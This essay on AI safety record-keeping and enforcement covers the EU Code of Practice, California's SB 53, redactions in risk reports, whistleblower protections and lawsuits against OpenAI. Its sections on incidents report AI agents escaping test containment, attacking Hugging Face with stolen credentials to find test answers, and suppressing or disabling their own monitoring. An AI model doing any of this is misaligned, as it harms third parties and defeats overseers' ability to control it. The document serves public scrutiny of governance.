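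Keeping these records takes money and staff time. Thezvi put the August Risk Report at 186 pages. The Code lets smaller companies provide less detail, and developers can cover several models in one report if the assessments depend on one another. Complying with both Europe and California need not double the work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. Frontier developers probably spend much more on running the tests than on writing them up.

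A more serious objection is that companies may produce paperwork in place of safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had a milder version of the problem. The report was long and careful, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web. The filters on those platforms were off at the time. A template with a heading for every known risk would not have helped, because nobody had identified this one.

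The EU Code offers a partial remedy by requiring developers to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are too few to verify a test score, but an official who reads them might notice that the questions were too easy or that the software had failed.

### What outsiders can read

Risk Reports are public, but Anthropic can redact them to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to justify each one briefly. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full text, but most of them may now get a version with minimal redactions. In the February report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including its title.

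Companies can legitimately redact some text to protect trade secrets, and instructions for defeating a safeguard clearly should not be public. But readers cannot tell a necessary redaction from one that only spares the company embarrassment. To address this in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

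Anthropic's current policy requires such an outside review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a public reader could not judge the conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust demands one. The Trust had not done so for the August report. Reviewers would see almost everything and could publish their disagreements if they left out confidential details.

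In August, Anthropic also asked one of its own models to review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review criticised the company for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have described it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but still left the incident out. A developer's own model is hardly independent, so its review is a weak substitute for an outside one. Still, without the review, the public would not have known to ask about the incident.

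SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. To guard against excessive redaction, the law requires the developer to describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer doesn't have to show outsiders the removed text at first, but it could not easily claim later that the text no longer exists.

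*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues), the broadest measurement of disclosure, scored developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed some of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Developers were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

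The index measures disclosure, which is a poor guide to the quality of internal records, so a developer with a low score could still keep excellent ones. Voluntary disclosure can also make the company that admits to the most failures look the least safe. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards.

### Decisions, exceptions and breaches

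Some record-keeping duties cover the decision a company makes after assessing a model's risks. Under the EU Code, the Model Report must justify why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. OpenAI promises to document such a justification, including the conditions that would undermine it.

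The conditions under which a company's argument would no longer hold may be the most useful part of the report. The claim "the risk is acceptable because our filters work" gives readers little information by itself. If the company adds that the argument fails once an outsider can reliably bypass the filters, anyone can later check whether that has happened. If it has, the Code requires an update.

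The AI Office can accept the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith, but only if the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for release, so the developer has little opportunity to rewrite its reasons after seeing how the model performs in public.

The Code is weaker on other decisions. Signatories must "keep track of" the key decisions in their risk management, but they can wait to compile this information until the AI Office requests it, and the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives no retention period for it. This flexibility means companies don't need a separate file for every meeting, but a company could also go through old emails two years later and assemble an account that makes its decisions look more orderly than they were.

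Exceptions have even less coverage. A signatory must give reasons if it departs from one of the Code's listed security measures or skips an independent evaluation, but neither the Code nor Anthropic's policy requires a general register of exceptions. Anthropic's missing filters show why a register would help. The setting that turned them off was in effect an exception for internal users that had spread to outside contractors. If every exception had needed a named owner and an expiry date, someone would have had to renew this one and might have asked who was using it.

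ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful for breaches. It calls any failure to meet a requirement a "nonconformity", whether or not harm results. The organisation must correct the failure, consider what caused it and whether similar failures exist elsewhere, and check that the remedy worked. It must also keep evidence of the nonconformity and of its response. A company would therefore have to record a skipped safety review even if the model proved harmless, provided the review was part of its certified system. The organisation decides how long to keep these records, and the public normally sees only the certificate. OpenAI says the standard informs its approach, which commits it to much less than certification would.

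### Incidents

The EU Code is most precise about serious incidents, such as a death or a major cybersecurity breach. A signatory must record when the incident began and ended, who suffered harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and its own response. The deadline for an initial report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The signatory must keep the documentation for at least five years after creating it or after the incident, whichever is later.

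SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. A skipped test that did no harm may not be covered by these duties or by OpenAI's own incident procedure.

Even a disclosed incident can be hard to reconstruct. In 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet and broken into real websites. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) lists questions the company had not fully answered, including which models, dates and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered, what prompts the models had received, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. In the letter, 141,006 is the number of runs Anthropic reviewed, but thezvi took it as the number of times a model had unintended internet access. These readings imply very different estimates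 of how common the problem was, and a one-line definition of the figure would have shown which was correct.

### What makes a record usable as evidence

An investigator needs to know that someone made the record when the events happened, because people who write afterward know how things ended and tend to remember their doubts or confidence accordingly. The date also matters because many safety duties require steps to happen in a certain order. A review can take place but come too late, as happened with GPT-4 in India.

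The record should also name the person who made each decision. If it lists only "the company" as having approved a release, nobody can tell whom to question. Companies may worry that naming people will lead to blame, but it also protects people, such as an engineer who advised against a release and would otherwise share responsibility for it.

Records need to identify versions because models, tests and rules all change. For several model generations, Anthropic tried to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data. It later found that the filters had been misconfigured without anyone noticing and that other websites had copies of the transcripts. According to thezvi, the company now suspects that all its production models with a knowledge cutoff after December 2024 trained on at least some of them. A dated history of the filter settings, linked to each training run,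 would have helped the company determine which models were affected.

An investigator must also be able to rule out later changes to a record. One common method is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of a file, and give it to someone outside the company. The company can keep the file secret, but if it changes the file, the hash will no longer match. Sending a complete Model Report to the AI Office has a similar effect. Financial regulators have long had rules about alterations to brokers' records, but the EU Code's documentation measure does not specify how to prevent alterations.

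Finally, the record must be complete enough for an outsider to follow the decision without relying on the memory of the people who made it. This is difficult even for a company that is trying. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR had access to five passages missing from the public version and to a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. If expert reviewers needed so many answers even with that access, an investigator arriving three years later, after half the staff had left, would have much more trouble following the decision.

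In practice, records are complete enough if someone who was not there could work out from them what the decision-maker knew, what they chose and why. This does not require keeping everything, and a million unsorted messages can make a decision as hard to reconstruct as having no records at all.

### One release, two records

A hypothetical developer tests version 7 of a model for its ability to help with biological weapons. It then trains the model further, mainly on programming, and releases version 9 on March 24. The table compares two records of the decision to release version 9.

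| | Weak record | Adequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2, nine days after release | March 23, the day before release |
| Decision-maker | "Leadership" | The head of research, by name, with the head of safety's written advice attached |
| Model | "The new model" | Version 9, with a hash of its files |
| Evidence | "Safety testing complete" | Six tests on version 7, two of them repeated on version 9, with links to the transcripts |
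| Reasoning | "No blocking issues" | Training on programming should not have increased biological ability, and the two repeated tests showed no increase |
| Dissent | None mentioned | One tester wanted to repeat all six tests first; the head of research explains why she did not wait |
| Exceptions | None mentioned | Filters off for two vaccine laboratories until April 30, with a named owner |
| Grounds for reversal | None mentioned | A higher score on any remaining test, or a reliable way around the filters |

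Everything in the weak record could be true. The developer completed its tests, and they revealed no problem serious enough to stop the release. But an outsider would probably assume that the tests covered the released model, when four of the six covered only an older version.

The adequate record makes the same decision look worse, because a critic could quote the tester's objection and ask why the company couldn't wait a few days. But the criticism would address the actual decision, and the company could defend it just as specifically. If the tester completes the remaining tests on April 2, she should add the results as a new entry without changing the original, so that nobody can mistake what the company learned in April for what it knew in March.

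The second record might take a few hours to write if the company already stores its test results properly. That is little time for a major release but too much for a minor bug fix. A sensible policy would require the full version only for new models, significant changes to safeguards, and exceptions to a required step.

### Candid records and the courts

The tester's objection would be useful to someone suing the company. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other, and a written warning that managers ignored can decide a case. Lawyers therefore often advise staff to be careful about what they write. If engineers then raise concerns only in conversation, the company loses the records it most needs.

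Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation helps responsible developers in court. They cite nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records could significantly reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance. They also argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because American courts can judge a company by what was reasonable even if its whole industry did less. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though few tugboats had one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo.

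By the same reasoning, a court might find it unreasonable for a developer to release a powerful model without recording who approved it, even if its competitors kept no such record either. But the tugboat case is only an analogy, and nuclear operators work under much more settled rules than AI developers do. The argument is also strongest for companies that behaved well, because thorough records help a developer that took a warning seriously and hurt one that ignored it. This is good for the public, but a manager can't always predict whether a jury will think the company took the warning seriously.

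Lawmakers could protect some candid analysis of AI incidents without hiding the facts. In American damages suits over air accidents, parties cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, but they can prove the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's post-mortem out of a damages suit while leaving its logs, test results and approvals available. The rule would have to define post-mortems narrowly, or companies would use the label to shield other embarrassing documents.

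A legal duty to keep records would also reduce the problem. When record-keeping is voluntary, a company that writes down its doubts takes a legal risk that competitors avoid by not recording theirs. If every developer must record its reasons and any dissent before a release, keeping no record is no longer safer, as long as a missing record has worse consequences for the developer than an embarrassing one.

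## When can the law punish a company for breaking its own framework?

Since January 1, 2026, California's attorney general has been able to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In the law's first year, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework in three releases. OpenAI's models also escaped a test environment and hacked another company, but this did not trigger any duty to report. In November, California sued OpenAI over the hack under much older laws, not SB 53.

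### What SB 53 requires and punishes

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies or people who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only "large" frontier developers must have a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year.

The framework must cover how the company manages catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

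Companies must address ten subjects, including their risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and internal use of models, but they largely choose what to promise on each. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the Act gives nobody the power to reject the justification. A company can therefore loosen a rule shortly before a release that would have broken it. It would have a harder time using a new version to excuse an earlier breach.

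Four kinds of failure can lead to a penalty.

| Failure | What the attorney general would have to show |
|---|---|
| Not publishing or sending a required document | The document is missing or does not meet the law's requirements |
| Making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | The statement was materially false or misleading; a company that spoke reasonably and in good faith has a defence |
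| Not reporting a critical safety incident | The event met the legal definition and the company missed the deadline |
| Breaking its own framework | The framework required something that the company did not do |

A company can be liable for the last failure even without harm or bad intent. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so it might be far less than the maximum for a harmless omission.

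Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million late in the process, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the smallest company required to have a framework, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The statute does not specify how to count violations, which could matter more than the cap if a company repeats the same mistake across many models.

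SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about new models, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But its penalty clause covers only large developers, so by Ostrom's test the smaller developers' duties are closer to norms than to rules, at least within this statute.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. SB 53 does much more to support company design and disclosure than government checks. It does not require audits or provide a routine right to inspect a company's records, so the attorney general has to learn of a possible breach in some other way.

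### The missing risk tiers

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three in each category and apply the safeguards for that tier.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that none of the system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section for any of the four categories. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in a published analysis that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, but the group could not have sued for the law's penalties itself.

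OpenAI had published other evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. The company told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

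Anyone can check that OpenAI promised to assign tiers and that its system cards contain none. The claim that it broke the law is an inference, because the company could have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken its framework. Even if it did, SB 53 separately required it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, and of their results, when it released each model. A tier looks like the main result of such an assessment, so withholding it may also have violated the law.

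OpenAI's best reply is probably that the Preparedness evaluations were the promised assessments under another name. That is fairly plausible for cyber offence and biological weapons, which both documents cover. It is much less plausible for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. A broken promise about harmful manipulation might fall outside SB 53, because that category appears in the EU's Code of Practice but not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The state's strongest case would therefore concern loss of control, which the definition clearly includes.

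Even if OpenAI lost completely, the penalty would be small for the company. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier as a violation.

The group had made an earlier accusation in February, before the new framework existed. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argued that OpenAI's classification of GPT-5.3-Codex as having high cybersecurity capability should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this was a misreading, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which the company believed it could not do.

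Under an internal policy, the company decides what its ambiguous promises mean. At Anthropic, for example, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. Under SB 53, a judge could decide instead. That is an improvement, but the state would still have to prove a breach, and ambiguous wording makes this harder. A company's lawyers therefore have some reason to keep its promises vague.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has not publicly brought a case over the missing tiers. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) said his office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, so a case remains possible.

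### Who can tell the state about a breach

Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, but some of its employees would. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a violation or danger.

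If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This is a demanding standard for a civil case. The employee can also recover legal fees and ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors each quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy for complaints about the chief executive, because the company must tell the other directors about the complaint but need not tell him.

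The main limit is that the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on billing and notices that a safety filter is off would probably not qualify. The legislature also removed contractors from the protections late in the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported critics' complaint that the final amendments protected too few people. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation.

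SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who took a concern to METR, as Korbak said he did in his job at OpenAI, could not count on this part of the law for protection.

### Why the July hack was not reportable

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. California alleges that the attack involved around 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face believed they were looking for the answers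 to a cybersecurity test.

The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A frontier developer normally has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But only four kinds of event count:

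- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

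Nobody died or suffered a physical injury in the Hugging Face attack, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. Only the last category comes close to fitting, since it requires no harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. However, bypassing a control does not necessarily mean deceiving the developer, and the conduct must also show an increase in catastrophic risk. One could argue that hundreds of agents coordinating a real cyberattack showed such an increase, but the state evidently did not think the incident qualified.

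The gap was partly deliberate. According to the legislature's analysis, late changes narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This spares companies from reporting every minor malfunction, but it also excludes near misses, which are often the best warning of a later disaster. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier, broader SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047.

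Other parts of SB 53 were little help. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but OpenAI was still testing these models. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and need not describe particular incidents.

In principle, the duty to follow the framework could still apply, because it has no harm threshold. If OpenAI had promised to isolate models during tests or monitor them continuously, the attack would be evidence that it had not done so. But *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside the law's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules. The law requires frameworks to cover subjects including the security of model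 weights, but it does not explicitly require companies to keep agents inside a test environment.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

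OpenAI's definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover another problem, which the company found and disclosed in October. Agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This did not necessarily involve a third party, but an agent that can switch off its own monitoring seems at least as worrying as one that steals test answers. A better definition would cover serious containment failures whether or not the model reached a third party.

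Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. The request may have been sincere, but it could also benefit the company commercially. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards took considerable engineering and computing power and delayed research. If every frontier developer had to bear similar costs, smaller competitors would probably find them harder to afford.

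### The suit California brought instead

On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He said in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

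California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total can exceed SB 53's $1 million because courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for a large number of misleading marketing communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

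The older laws also provide remedies that SB 53's penalty clause lacks. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the practices. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would be a corrective action. It could matter far more to the company than a few million dollars, and OpenAI could face further penalties if it disobeyed.

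The case also depends heavily on records. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If true, this shows how a company can frustrate an investigation even if it has kept good records. A clear legal duty to report the incidents when they happened would have left less to dispute.

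OpenAI told Boone that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

### When a safety promise becomes a deception

Bonta alleges, in part, that OpenAI deceived people about its safety practices. A deception claim can make a voluntary statement enforceable even if no AI law applies. For example, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Evidence that nobody was watching the agents would contradict that assurance.

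A broken promise is harder to punish as deception than a false description of current practice. A company that promises to test every model and fails to do so a year later was not necessarily lying when it made the promise, though leaving the claim on its website after abandoning the practice would be misleading. Vague assurances are even harder to punish, because a court might treat a statement like "we take safety seriously" as ordinary corporate boasting. Investigators can check a specific claim, such as "we monitor every test", against the company's logs.

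Other states have similar laws. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, as someone with authority over the product, whereas SB 53 penalizes only the company.

State officials can also apply pressure without suing. A coalition of attorneys general called on OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the July breach until it could show the work was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a demand carries an implicit threat because many attorneys general can bring consumer protection cases if the company ignores it.

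Private groups have also used California's Unfair Competition Law. On November 12, four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order, not penalties. Only public officials can seek penalties under that law. The organisations may first have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property, a requirement that has defeated many such suits.

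A private group might still try to obtain a court order requiring a company to follow its SB 53 framework. California courts have long allowed plaintiffs to treat a violation of a statute as an "unlawful" business practice, even where that statute gives them no right to sue. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's own civil penalties, but the law also preserves remedies under other laws. It is uncertain whether a court would accept such a suit, and the company would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state.

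### What changes in a prospectus

When a company sells shares, its safety statements also reach investors. Anthropic filed the second amendment to its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 10, 2026. In it, the company said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", referring to a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

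Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filing with its two earlier versions. In the original of October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the first amendment, on November 2, Anthropic added that this had already occurred. The second amendment dropped a statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

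These changes make sense in light of securities law. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood when it took effect or was misleading because it left out a material fact. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A warning about a possible problem can mislead investors if the problem has already occurred. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed partly because the company had allegedly presented a security risk as hypothetical after discovering a serious flaw. That case concerned Alphabet's regular reports, not an initial share sale, but it shows why a lawyer would want to replace "may" with "has".

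The prospectus therefore seems to have revealed an important judgement under Anthropic's safety policy before the usual safety publications did, but not in enough detail to check it. As Zinner notes, Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its redactions prevented METR from sharing some of the relevant forecasts.

Securities law requires Anthropic to describe its policy accurately, but doesn't require it to follow the policy. If the company tells investors that it may change its safeguards and then does so, they will have little basis for a claim. Investors must also have lost money. An investor whose shares rose because the company skipped a costly test would have no damages to recover, even if the public faced a greater risk. A securities claim is most useful when a company has claimed to follow a procedure that it had abandoned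 and its share price falls after the truth comes out. Investors' losses could then far exceed any penalty under SB 53.

### From company rules to state rules

Two days after Bonta's suit, California's government published proposals that would move away from SB 53's basic design. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state, not companies, set baseline safety standards. Developers would also have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

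The proposals would also expand incident reporting and require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Under SB 53, a company that promises six tests and performs five can be in more legal trouble than one that promises two and performs both, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A common minimum set by the state would weaken that incentive. But officials would have to write good standards for systems that change every few months, and a poor standard could require every developer to run the wrong test. The state could let companies add their own commitments above the minimum, though it would then have to decide whether to penalise breaches of those as well.

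A shutdown order could reduce the damage from an attack like the one on Hugging Face while it was still going on. It would not have helped during the first days, when neither OpenAI nor the state knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The power is therefore of little use without rapid detection and reporting.

California Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Most of the new recommendations would need further legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have a large say in whether they become law.

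### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model to SB 53. The terms agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 included fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed. The terms also require companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

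The higher fine for repeat violations resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, though $3 million is still small for a developer with billions in revenue.

Illinois has also enacted its bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York legislation. Its most important addition is a yearly independent audit, which *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026) lists alongside the duty to develop a risk framework. An auditor who had to compare OpenAI's framework with its releases every year could find missing tiers without waiting for a watchdog to notice them. The audit's effect would depend largely on what the auditor could see and whether the findings reached somebody with the power to act on them.

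The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. Other parts of the Act have separate ceilings, which for most companies are also the higher of two figures: 7% or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI, 3% or €15 million for breaches of most duties on high-risk systems, and 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect information.

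The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider for refusing access or supplying misleading information. A company that answered a request with blog posts and heavily redacted messages, as California alleges OpenAI did, could be fined for the answer itself. The powers are only four months old, and there is still little practice to judge them by.

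Breaking its own framework has a less direct legal effect for a company in Europe than in California. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A signatory that ignores its framework breaks a commitment in the Code, but the Commission can fine it only after establishing a breach of the Act. A company cannot escape its legal duties by promising little, because the Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

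### Whether federal law overrides the states

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so Congress could displace it by passing a statute that overrides state rules on frontier AI. Congress does not appear to have done so. Newsom complained on November 18 that the federal government had failed to create any meaningful oversight of AI, and California was still planning to expand its own law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation that created a task force to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

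Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it would violate California law.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would draw on the California, New York and Illinois measures and then displace state law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed the proposal, warned that state laws could be displaced before the federal system was ready. Congress can displace them in a single vote, but building tests, training assessors and staffing a federal evaluator could take years, during which developers might be under neither system. The proposed evaluator could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Delaying preemption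 until the federal system could evaluate models and impose penalties would avoid most of this problem, but companies would face several sets of state rules in the meantime.

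## Have AI companies kept promises that carried no penalty?

Until August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, almost every promise frontier developers made about severe risks was voluntary. That period is a rough test of whether companies keep such promises without the threat of a penalty, and the results are mixed. Companies usually kept promises that were easy to keep and easy to see, such as describing what a model could do. For difficult or hidden measures, there is often no public evidence either way. Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before having to act on it.

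### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on AI safety and security. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The promises included having testers attack the models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, and publishing the models' capabilities and limits. Nobody set up a way to monitor the companies' compliance.

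In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

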